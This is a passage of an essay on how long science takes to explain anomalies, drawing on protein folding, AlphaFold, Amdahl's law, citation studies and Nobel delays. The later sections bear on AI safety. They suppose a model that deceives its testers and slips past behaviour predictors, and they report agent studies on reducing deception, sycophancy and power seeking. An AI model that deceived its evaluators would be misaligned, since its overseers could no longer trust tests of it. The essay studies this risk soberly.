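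Some experiments also suggest that proteins follow set pathways. In one method, biochemists replace certain hydrogen atoms in a protein with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and let the protein fold in ordinary water. Parts of the chain still exposed to the water swap their deuterium for hydrogen, while parts already folded keep it. The biochemists stop the process at different times to see which parts fold first. In the protein cytochrome c, the same intermediate stages always appeared in the same order.

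On this evidence, Walter Englander and his collaborators proposed that proteins fold in units of about 20 to 30 amino acids, called *foldons*, each of which helps the next one to form. In the funnel picture, by contrast, folding can start almost anywhere. The deuterium method averages over a huge number of molecules, so it cannot show whether they all take the same route. Bustamante and colleagues considered the dispute unresolved in 2025 and hoped that single-molecule experiments would settle it.

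David Shaw's group built a supercomputer called Anton to simulate the motion of a protein's atoms, and used it on 12 small proteins in water. The proteins folded and unfolded more than 400 times, and the simulated structures came within 4.5 ångströms of the real ones. Like simulations of turbulence, which record every velocity in the flow, these simulations record the position of every atom but have not produced a general mechanism. The proteins were also unusually small and fast-folding. *Deep Learning for Protein Complex Prediction and Design* (2026) says that simulating the folding of larger, slower proteins still takes too much computation to be practical.

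### AlphaFold 2 at CASP

The third question has had a regular public test since 1994. Every other summer, the organisers of CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction) give research groups the sequences of around 100 proteins whose structures experimenters have determined but not yet released. The groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the real structures.

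To compute the main score, GDT-TS, the assessors lay the prediction over the real structure and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. The score is the average of the four percentages, so it runs from 0 to 100. In 2012 Dill and MacCallum treated a score of 85 as accurate enough to start developing a drug, and the best predictions reached it for only about 10 percent of the proteins.

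According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, prediction accuracy improved slowly until 2016, and difficult proteins still could not be predicted well. Accuracy jumped in 2018, when the first AlphaFold competed, and again in 2020 with AlphaFold 2, which came close to experimental accuracy on a large share of its targets.

AlphaFold 2 starts by comparing a protein's sequence with related ones from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often requires a matching mutation in the other. Positions that tend to change together are therefore probably close together in space. The network, which has 93 million weights, learned to combine such clues with patterns in structures that experimenters had already determined. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that AlphaFold 2 does not explicitly derive a structure from any compact theory of folding.

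In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry "for protein structure prediction". David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

### Whether this solved folding

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the prize under the headline "They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures". A year later, Bustamante and colleagues wrote that the code remains undefined. They agree that AlphaFold has largely solved the prediction problem, but call it a black box that explains little about how proteins fold and does not show why only some sequences fold at all. The disagreement is mostly over the word "code", which can mean a working procedure for predicting structure from sequence or a set of rules that people can understand.

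Some biologists doubt that even prediction is solved. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* points to orphan proteins, which have no known relatives to compare them with. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, often predicts their structures badly, and in the hardest cases does worse than AlphaFold 2.

It is harder to tell whether the networks have learned any physics that people could extract. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) altered the sequences of 200 proteins and gave them to AlphaFold 3. They chose changes that should do the most damage, such as replacing a small amino acid that avoids water with a large one that attracts it. With 40 percent of the amino acids changed, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. Its confidence score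 fell only gradually, and with 20 percent changed the score averaged 0.62, still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for trusting a prediction.

Related natural proteins often share a fold even when more than half of their amino acids differ, so a good predictor should ignore many mutations. But those mutations survived natural selection, whereas Feldman and colleagues used mutations that were meant to be destructive. They did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory, so the true structures of most of them are unknown. Their test of 15 fold-switching proteins is stronger evidence, because earlier experiments had shown which mutations change the fold. AlphaFold 3 still mostly predicted the original fold. Feldman and colleagues conclude that it may rely heavily on memorised structures.

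Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, found signs of real chemistry in three other predictors, one of them a close copy of AlphaFold 2. They identified the direction in each network's internal values that represents electric charge, and used it to make two neighbouring helices look oppositely charged. In some cases all three networks then predicted a hairpin, two strands side by side, as they might if opposite charges pulled the strands together. In ESMFold, one of the three, they also gave both strands of existing hairpins the same charge, and the predicted strands moved about 10 ångströms apart.

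*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026), a separate study of ESMFold, describes the model's calculation as a circuit of named concepts and reports that known biochemistry supports about 73 percent of the links between them.

These findings are compatible with the mutation tests, because a network can represent the fact that opposite charges attract and still predict a familiar structure for an unusual sequence that should fold differently. Feldman and colleagues also found ESMFold more sensitive to mutations than AlphaFold 3, so results from one predictor may not hold for another.

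### Whether the networks know the route

AlphaFold 2 refines its predicted structure in stages, and the paper that introduced it, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, comes with videos of the intermediate structures. In one, the two halves of a protein form early and then take longer to settle against each other. The stages are steps in a calculation and need not match anything a real protein does, even though the video looks like folding.

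Carlos Outeiral and colleagues tested this in their 2022 paper *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics*. They treated the intermediate structures from eight prediction programs, including AlphaFold 2, as predicted folding pathways for 170 proteins. Experiments had shown that 90 of these proteins fold in a single step and 80 pass through intermediate stages. The predicted pathways contained some information about which group a protein belonged to, but a trivial rule based on features such as chain length did better.

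Later work is more favourable. Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, cites a study by Chang and Perez, who ran AlphaFold 2 without related sequences and got intermediate structures consistent with experiments. Mehta smoothed and shrank the network's weights and observed how its predictions degraded. For the small protein ubiquitin, the contacts between parts of the chain broke in the same order as when chemists unfold it, while random noise of the same size produced only broken chains. But he tested only three proteins, and for one that has two folds, the method never recovered the second. He also makes no claim about the order of events in time.

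In November 2026, *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* introduced FoldScape, a network that generates a protein's structures at a chosen stage of folding, such as when half of the final contacts have formed. If it proves reliable, biologists will be able to predict both the intermediate stages and the final structure, but they could still lack a general rule that explains either.

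### Three lags from one case

The folding problem gives a different lag for each of its questions.

| Question | Start | End | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| What code relates sequence to structure? | 1961, Anfinsen | None | 65, still open |
| How can folding be so fast? | 1969, Levinthal | 1992, Zwanzig's model | 23 |
| Can a computer predict the structure? | 1961, Anfinsen | 2020, AlphaFold 2 | 59 |

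Each figure can be disputed even with fixed rules for dating. The 23 years become 28 if the end date is Karplus's report that the field had changed its mind. If an answer to the second question must give a mechanism in Dill and MacCallum's sense, that question is still open after 57 years. The third is also open if an answer must cover orphan proteins. But the choice of question matters more than these disputes. People who agree on the facts could say that protein folding took 23 years to explain, that it took 59, or that it hasn't been explained yet.

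The question with the shortest lag was also the least demanding. Zwanzig's model needed only a general bias, so it did not have to describe any real protein. Prediction had to work for particular proteins, which took data as well as ideas. The public archive of protein structures held about 1,600 entries when CASP began in 1994 and more than 80,000 by 2012, and AlphaFold 2 could not have learned without such a collection. In how much it explains, AlphaFold 2 is closer to Balmer's formula than to Bohr's model of the atom, though it is far more complex than Balmer's one-line formula.

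### The same split in deep learning

Scaling laws also predict without explaining. If the exponent α is 0.1, a network with ten times as many weights has a loss about 10^(−0.1) = 0.79 times as large. A developer can use this to plan a training run without knowing why α is 0.1 or at what size the pattern will stop holding.

Training has its own version of Levinthal's argument, in which a random search through billions of weights would never find a good setting. The gradient biases every step, as the energy penalty does in Zwanzig's model, so training no longer seems impossible. But this doesn't explain why training so rarely gets stuck, which corresponds to the question of how rough a protein's funnel is. We also can't use it to predict which algorithm the finished network will use, since the same argument applies to every network.

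AlphaFold belongs on both the biology and deep learning sides of the comparison, because finding out how it works is a scientific problem of its own, as *Starting at Go* observes. Biologists who wanted to understand protein folding now have a second complicated system to understand.

Each kind of understanding would help a safety engineer with a different job. A scaling law forecasts the next model's loss, which helps the engineer plan when to have stricter tests ready. The engineer might also want a program closer to AlphaFold, one that learns from many models' past behaviour to predict what a new model will do. Such a program could catch a lot of ordinary faults, but the mutation tests suggest that it might keep predicting familiar behaviour, with fairly high confidence, for a model that is unlike the earlier ones. A model that deceives its testers could well be such a case.

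A general theory of training, comparable to the funnel, would show which kinds of solution training tends to reach and how the data or the training rule changes this. The engineer could learn from it that a certain method generally makes deception more likely, but not whether a particular model is deceptive. Finding that out would take something like the folding code, a way to work out from the weights what a network will do with untried inputs. Bustamante and colleagues want the folding code for a similar reason, to explain why a particular mutation makes a protein misfold and cause disease.

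They also want to know at which step folding goes wrong. An engineer who understood the course of training equally well could look for the point where a harmful tendency first appears and change the training there, instead of trying to remove the tendency from the finished model.

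## Whether more researchers shorten the lag

AlphaFold 2 learned from a public archive of protein structures that separate laboratories had worked out one at a time. Twice as many laboratories could have filled the archive in roughly half the time, but it is much less clear that adding biologists would have sped up the search for the folding code as much, because nobody knows how to divide up that search.

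People who expect quick explanations in deep learning can point to the size of the field. Simon and colleagues are optimistic partly because the technology's success has attracted physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists, so "more and more diverse minds" are working on the theory. They give no head count, but deep learning certainly has far more researchers than solid-state physics had in the 1930s.

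### A model with two parts

Suppose that a lag has a serial part S, made up of steps that must follow one another however many people there are, and a parallel part P, which people can share out. With N times as many researchers, the lag becomes

lag = S + P/N

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel.

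For superconductivity, suppose that the 15 years before quantum mechanics were serial and the other 31 were parallel. Ten times as many physicists would then have needed

15 + 31/10 ≈ 18 years

If the whole lag had been parallel, they would have needed only 4.6 years. The last seven years, when physicists lacked the concept of pairing, may also have been serial, which would raise S to 22 years.

| Physicists, as a multiple of the real number | Lag if S = 0 | Lag if S = 15 | Lag if S = 22 |
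|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | 23 | 30.5 | 34 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 18.1 | 24.4 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 15.3 | 22.2 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how the 46 years divide. Even the wait for quantum mechanics may not have been purely serial. More physicists might have developed the theory sooner, though probably not by working on superconductors.

The time spent waiting for someone to have an idea is the hardest to classify. It is parallel if researchers think independently. If each of 100 physicists has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting on the idea in a given year, the average wait is about ten years, and with 1,000 physicists it is about one year. But in the 1930s the uranium groups in Rome and Berlin both assumed that a neutron could not split the nucleus, and a third group with the same belief would have added little. A larger field therefore shortens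 this kind of wait only if the newcomers try different things, and the diversity that Simon and colleagues mention may matter more than the number of researchers.

### More researchers for each doubling

The best-known studies of how research changes as it grows measure things that are easy to count, such as citations, patents and the density of computer chips, rather than how long explanations take.

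*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with its results across industries, products and firms. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. Its main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the model's terms, N grew more than 18-fold, but the wait for each doubling stayed the same because P grew just as fast.

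The result depends partly on how progress is measured. Doubling the density of an early-1970s chip added a few thousand transistors, while doubling a recent one adds billions, so transistors gained per researcher have risen enormously. Chips also differ from anomalies because engineers can keep trying to double density, whereas physicists had to explain superconductivity in mercury only once. The finding would still matter for deep learning if researchers solve the easy puzzles first, because the remaining ones would then take more work than the edge of stability did.

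### Crowded fields

A larger field might also make it harder to notice a good idea. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared each year's ranking of the 50 most cited papers in a subject with the next year's. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 when a subject produced 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it produced 100,000, so in larger fields the same papers tended to stay near the top.

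Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers judge a new paper by how it relates to papers they already know, which encourages authors to stay close to familiar work. New ideas also compete for attention. Chu and Evans compare this to dropping sand on a pile so fast that small avalanches interfere with one another and no single grain can set off a large one.

They also used a *disruption index*, which measures whether later authors treat a paper as a fresh start:

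D = (nᵢ − nⱼ)/(nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both, and nₖ is the number that cite only the references. If these counts are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. In fields with 1,000 papers a year, about 49 percent of papers had a D above zero, compared with 27 percent in fields with 10,000 papers a year and 13 percent in fields with 100,000.

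The share of papers that rank in the top 5 percent for disruption also fell, from 8.8 percent in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.6 percent in fields with 100,000. But the number of such papers rose from 88 a year to 600, so a field with a hundred times as many papers had about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If explanations followed the same pattern, a larger field would still explain its anomalies sooner, though by much less than its size suggests.

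Causation could also run the other way, with agreement leading a field to grow. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, consider whether a new field explores various approaches until it settles on a fruitful one, which then attracts more people. They find that field size matters even after accounting for the passage of time, but they do not claim to have ruled out every other cause.

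Disruption is also a poor measure of whether a paper explains an anomaly. Papers that cite the explanation will often also cite the original report of the anomaly, which lowers D for the explanation even if everyone accepts it.

### Small teams and large ones

Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, applied the same index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They found that small teams were more likely to introduce new directions, while large teams were more likely to develop existing ones. The difference appears even between teams of one and ten people, according to The Conversation. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, told the site that small teams take more chances because they risk less money and fewer careers.

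A field can grow by adding small teams, so their success is not an argument against a large field. Gold explained pulsars alone, Meitner and Frisch explained fission as a pair, and three physicists explained superconductivity with BCS theory. But some explanations also need a large team. One such team built and ran the detector that settled the solar neutrino puzzle.

Small teams may also wait longer for their work to be accepted, the point at which a lag ends. Wu and his co-authors say that small teams' work experiences "a much longer citation delay" (quoted in ZME Science, 2019).

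### The dispute over falling disruptiveness

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used a version of the disruption index to argue that papers and patents had become less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. Vincent Holst and colleagues objected that many older papers appear in the databases without their references. No later paper can be counted as citing those missing references, so nⱼ and nₖ are both zero, and a single later citation gives the older paper a D of 1, the highest possible score. As record-keeping improved, these false top scores would have become rarer, which would look like a fall in disruptiveness.

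Park's group replied that the decline remains after they account for papers with no recorded references. The same objection could affect Chu and Evans's disruption figures, but not their finding that the most cited papers tend to stay the most cited. Even if Park's group is right, a fall in the average paper's disruption score would not show that anomalies take longer to explain.

### The time it takes to prove a conjecture

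*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which Funk also worked on, comes closest to measuring a lag. It covers 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million patents. Publications grew exponentially, but the study's measure of knowledge grew roughly linearly. That measure is the difference between two entropies of the citation network, so it reflects how citations organise the papers, not their content.

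The straight line may come from the mathematics of the measure. An entropy over n papers is at most log₂ n, which rises by 1 each time n doubles. If the number of papers doubles at regular intervals, this limit rises linearly, and the measure cannot keep growing faster than that. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their index is new and not yet widely accepted.

Their other test, which doesn't depend on the index, covered 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960. They found no significant change in the time from a conjecture's first statement to its proof, although mathematics grew greatly over those six decades. On its face, this suggests that extra mathematicians did not shorten the wait.

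But the list includes only proved conjectures, so it leaves out the censored cases, which are still open. Old problems also distort the trend. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, after a lag of over 350 years. If mathematicians get better at solving old problems, the average lag rises, which can hide faster progress on new ones. A conjecture also differs from an anomaly because someone has already proposed the answer and only the proof is missing, whereas physicists in 1911 had yet to come up with the BCS theory of superconductivity.

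The cuprates are a more direct example, though only one, of many researchers failing to find an explanation, since tens of thousands of papers have not led to agreement.

### AI agents on problems with a score

AI agents could expand the deep learning workforce much faster than universities can. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested such agents at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including deception and *sycophancy*, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that reduced the misbehaviour in a small model. The agents could read one another's results, and each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

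For comparison, 28 people who had published on the relevant problems each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the people could not revise their proposals after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Comparing the agents' own runs is more informative. The 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. For this kind of task, agents apparently don't need an experienced person to tell them where to start.

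But people had already supplied the benchmarks, and a researcher trying to explain why large networks generalise has no score to improve. The agents were also looking for methods that work. A method that reduces deception is useful for safety but can leave the cause of deception unexplained, much as batch normalization sped up training before anyone knew why.

The agents also tended to propose similar methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 percent used the same family of training techniques. A thousand copies of one model might therefore produce only as much variety as a few independent researchers when the field needs an unusual idea. Requiring novelty may partly fix this. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as sufficiently novel, the winning methods were rated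 more novel than the human proposals. In wider tests of behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

### AI agents on open questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that had no score. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain type of model. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results.

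The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. One reviewer complained that after a few signals failed, the agent concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents' initial hypotheses were similar to the human authors'. But both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human reviewers did, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget alone would probably not have helped.

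Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better. For now, the results suggest that agents can take over much of the parallel work, but a person still has to judge which ideas deserve a second attempt. Human researchers also drop good ideas too early, as Meitner did when she told Strassmann to discard his barium result. When researchers in a field think differently from one another, someone else may pick the idea up, but copies of one model might all drop it for the same reason.

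OpenAI's figures show a similar division of labour. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) notes that the company judged this by its own metrics. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) cautions that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the research priorities.

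OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Amdahl's law shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a researcher spends 60 percent of a project writing code and running experiments, and 40 percent deciding what to try and what the results mean. If agents make the first 60 percent ten times faster, the project takes

0.40 + 0.60/10 = 0.46

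of the original time. The researcher works only about twice as fast overall.

### Faster steps

AI could do one thing that extra people cannot, which is to shorten the serial steps themselves. If agents complete each step v times as fast, the lag becomes

lag = S/v + P/N

In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, an agent took at most about an hour and a half per attempt on average, including training and scoring. At that rate, a chain of 20 experiments, each designed in response to the one before, would take about 30 hours, compared with 20 weeks for a person who ran one a week.

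Some steps are slow for other reasons. Chen and colleagues warn that harder alignment failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Faster-thinking agents cannot shorten those runs. OpenAI also lists computing power as a limit that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear.

The remaining serial steps involve finding new concepts, such as pairing in superconductors. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof suggests that AI can sometimes supply ideas that people have failed to find for decades. But mathematicians had stated exactly what needed proving, and software could check each step. Nobody has stated as exactly what would count as explaining why neural networks generalise, so it is much harder to tell whether a plausible answer is a good one.

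Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that many alignment research tasks have results that are hard to judge. One of their main worries is that AI agents could therefore produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Researchers could then believe they had explained something when they had not, as may have happened in deep learning with batch normalization until 2018.

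Simon and colleagues think AI is unlikely to solve deep learning theory on its own, and expect breakthroughs to come from human scientists who use it. If they are right, the time people need to check and absorb an explanation belongs to the serial part and may not shrink much. Mathematicians had not finished reviewing the Navier–Stokes proof more than two months after OpenAI published it.

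## What the counted lags show

Researchers have mostly counted delays in recognition or reward, because these are easier to measure than the time it takes to explain an anomaly. Databases record citations, and the Nobel Foundation publishes the date of every prize. A few studies come closer to measuring how long explanations took, and well-documented cases such as pulsars and superconductivity allow a rough direct count.

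### Papers that wait for readers

A *sleeping beauty* is a paper that scientists ignore for years and then suddenly start to cite. Its lag is the time from publication to the burst of citations. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) looked at 1,035,533 physics papers that had averaged at most one citation a year for their first ten years. Only 389 of them, about one in 2,700, averaged at least five a year over the next ten. Of those, 41 averaged at least ten a year, and seven averaged at least 20.

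These numbers depend on where the thresholds are. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided thresholds by giving every paper a score, the *beauty coefficient*:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ)/max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations a paper receives t years after publication. On a graph of yearly citations, ℓₜ is the height at year t of the straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. The sum runs over the years up to that peak. Suppose nobody cites a paper until its tenth year, when it gets 20 citations. The line rises by 2 a year, so B is 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. If the same 20 citations came in the twentieth year, B would be 190. A paper whose citations rose steadily to the peak would score 0. A paper "awakens" in the year when its citations are furthest below the line.

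Ke and colleagues computed B for 22 million papers from all the sciences. The scores spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. The 15 highest-scoring papers slept for 46 to 101 years, with a median of 67. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way to summarise many variables with a few, awoke in 2002. About 80 percent of the top 1,000 papers got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines.

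These delays are poor stand-ins for explanation lags because the clock starts when a useful result appears, whether or not anyone was puzzled. Pearson's method worked in 1901, but a century passed before there were scientists who needed it. The end date can mislead too. Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in a 1935 paper that quantum mechanics is incomplete, and citations to it took off only in 1994. By then, physicists had largely dealt with the argument through John Bell's 1964 theorem and the experiments that tested it. Still, an explanation that nobody reads cannot end a lag, and the smooth spread of scores suggests that mild neglect is common.

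### From discovery to Nobel Prize

*The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) measured the time from the publication of prize-winning work to the prize. That delay has grown in physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine.

| Field | Over 20 years, before 1940 | Over 20 years, after 1985 | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
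| Physics | 11% | 60% | 61% | 15% |
| Chemistry | 15% | 52% | 48% | 18% |
| Physiology or medicine | 24% | 49% | 45% | 9% |

An exponential curve fitted to the physics delays grows 1.2 percent a year, doubling about every 58 years. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* reports average delays of 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine for the decade up to 2023. Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* counts from the earliest key research over the whole history of the prizes, and finds averages of 20 or 21 years and a maximum of 61. Delays were long again in 2026, when Henri Kagan shared the chemistry prize for effects he had described in 1986 (SUCCESS, *The 2026 Nobel Prize Winners Played a Very Long Game*, 2026).

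Becattini and colleagues suspect that great discoveries in fundamental science have become rarer, so prize committees reward older work. They also consider the opposite explanation, that there are now more great discoveries than prizes, so winners have to wait. They think this is less likely, partly because some recent work, such as the discovery of graphene, won quickly. Neither possibility concerns how long it takes to explain an anomaly.

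Four familiar cases show how little the two kinds of lag have to do with each other.

| Case | Explanation lag | Prize-winning work to prize |
|---|---|---|
| Pulsars | 3 months | 6 years (1968–1974) |
| Fractional quantum Hall effect | 1 year | About 15 years (1982–83 to 1998) |
| Superconductivity | 46 years | 15 years (1957–1972) |
| Superconductivity in cuprates | 40 years, still open | 1 year (1986–1987) |

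The lag before a prize can start with an anomaly, as for the cuprates, with the explanation of one, as for BCS theory, or with a proposal for an instrument. Francis Halzen, who won the 2026 physics prize, proposed the IceCube neutrino observatory in 1988, and it took more than 20 years to complete.

### From observation to correct concept

The closest thing to a published count of explanation lags is *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025), by the philosopher of science Schindler. He reviewed the physics prizes from 1972 to 2024 and found 33 for discovering a new kind of thing or a new property of one. Theory had predicted 14 of these discoveries, and the other 19 were surprises. For each surprise, he counted the years from the first observation to the first concept that was at least partly correct. The median was one year and the mean was 13.1. In six cases the concept came in the same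 year as the observation, while superconductivity took 46 years.

This count gives some support to people who expect explanations within months, but it is biased in their favor. The Nobel committee normally waits until physicists understand a discovery, so the list leaves out almost every case that is still open. Schindler found only one exception, the cuprates. The count also accepts a partly correct concept, which is a lower standard than an accepted explanation. Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz reported a planet orbiting a Sun-like star in 1995, and Queloz recalled that astronomers took years to accept it. In some cases, the right theory also existed before the surprise. James Bjorken predicted a pattern in 1967 that experimenters found in 1968 without looking for it. They then asked him to interpret the data, which became the first strong evidence for quarks.

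The 14 predicted discoveries took much longer, with a median of 38 years from theory to observation. In Nobel-winning physics, finding a concept for a surprising observation has usually taken less time than observing what a theory predicted.

### From conjecture to proof

The dates are clearer in mathematics. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) uses 144 conjectures from Wikipedia's list for which dates could be found. Mathematicians had proved or disproved 60 of them by January 2012, and the other 84 were still open. The lag is the number of years between a conjecture's statement and its proof or disproof.

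The rate of new conjectures rises by about 2 percent a year, so most of those on the list are too recent to have gone unsettled for long. After Hisano and Sornette corrected for this, the waits roughly fit an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.01 a year. At that rate, a conjecture takes 100 years to settle on average, and half are settled within 69 years. But other distributions fitted about as well, and Hisano and Sornette warn that the list probably omits many conjectures that were settled within a few years or decades. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) used the Kaplan–Meier estimator on a similar list, got a half-life of 117 years, and gives a similar warning.

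Hisano and Sornette also forecast a 41 percent chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. The problem, which dates from 1971, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. An earlier estimate in New Scientist, based on 18 solved problems and no open ones, had been about 50 percent. P versus NP was still open in July 2026, when Stuff's *New age of mathematics may be dawning thanks to AI* (2026) counted it among six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems.

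One miss is weak evidence against a forecast of 41 percent, but the forecast itself looks too high. A constant rate of 0.01 a year gives

1 − exp(−0.01 × 53) ≈ 41 percent

for the 53 years from 1971 to 2024. In 2012, however, everyone knew that the first 41 of those years had passed without a solution. The chance for the remaining 12 was

1 − exp(−0.01 × 12) ≈ 11 percent

Hisano and Sornette write that they also allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, which would raise the second figure. But the match with the first figure suggests that they counted from 1971.

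The historical rate may no longer apply, because AI has started to settle conjectures. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Stuff points out that AI has failed on far more problems than it has solved. In any case, these waits don't include the time spent searching for an idea, since a conjecture already proposes the answer.

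### Ten anomalies

None of these studies both measures the time from an anomaly to its accepted explanation and includes unsolved cases. The table below does both, but for only ten anomalies. They are well-documented cases from physics and astronomy, picked by hand rather than sampled, and a different choice would give different results.

| Anomaly | Start | End | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
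| Nuclear fission | Barium from uranium, December 1938 | Meitner and Frisch, January 1939 | 0.1 |
| Pulsars | Discovery paper, February 1968 | Gold, May 1968 | 0.25 |
| Fractional quantum Hall effect | 1982 | Laughlin, 1983 | 1 |
| Pioneer spacecraft | 1998 | Heat model, 2012 | 14 |
| Orbit of Uranus | Bouvard's tables, 1821 | Neptune, 1846 | 25 |
| Solar neutrinos | 1968 | Sudbury results, 2002 | 34 |
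| Superconductivity in cuprates | 1986 | None | 40, still open |
| Superconductivity | 1911 | BCS theory, 1957 | 46 |
| Orbit of Mercury | 1859 | General relativity, 1915 | 56 |
| Turbulence | Reynolds, 1883 | None | 143, still open |

### A constant rate

The simplest model supposes that each open anomaly has the same chance λ of an explanation in any year, whatever its age. An anomaly that took t years then contributes a factor λe^(−λt) to the probability of the data, and one that is still open after t years contributes e^(−λt). The eight explained anomalies waited about 176 years between them and the two open ones 183, a total of 359. Multiplying the ten factors gives

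λ⁸e^(−359λ)

which is largest when

λ = 8/359 ≈ 0.022 a year

The half-life, the time by which half of all anomalies would have an explanation, is ln 2/λ, or about 31 years. Leaving out the two unsolved anomalies would cut the estimate to about 15 years.

The half-life estimate depends heavily on turbulence, which accounts for 143 of the 359 years. Without it, the half-life falls to about 19 years. With only eight explanations, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 16 to 72 years even if the ten cases were a random sample.

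### The Kaplan–Meier median

The Kaplan–Meier estimator requires no assumption about the rate at which anomalies are explained. Each time an anomaly is explained, the estimator multiplies its current estimate of the share still unexplained by the fraction of anomalies under observation that stayed open.

| Lag in years | Open just before | Share that stayed open | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
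| 0.1 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 1 | 8 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 14 | 7 | 6/7 | 60% |
| 25 | 6 | 5/6 | 50% |
| 34 | 5 | 4/5 | 40% |
| 46 | 3 | 2/3 | 27% |
| 56 | 2 | 1/2 | 13% |

The count of open anomalies drops from four to three without an explanation because the record for the cuprates stops at 40 years.

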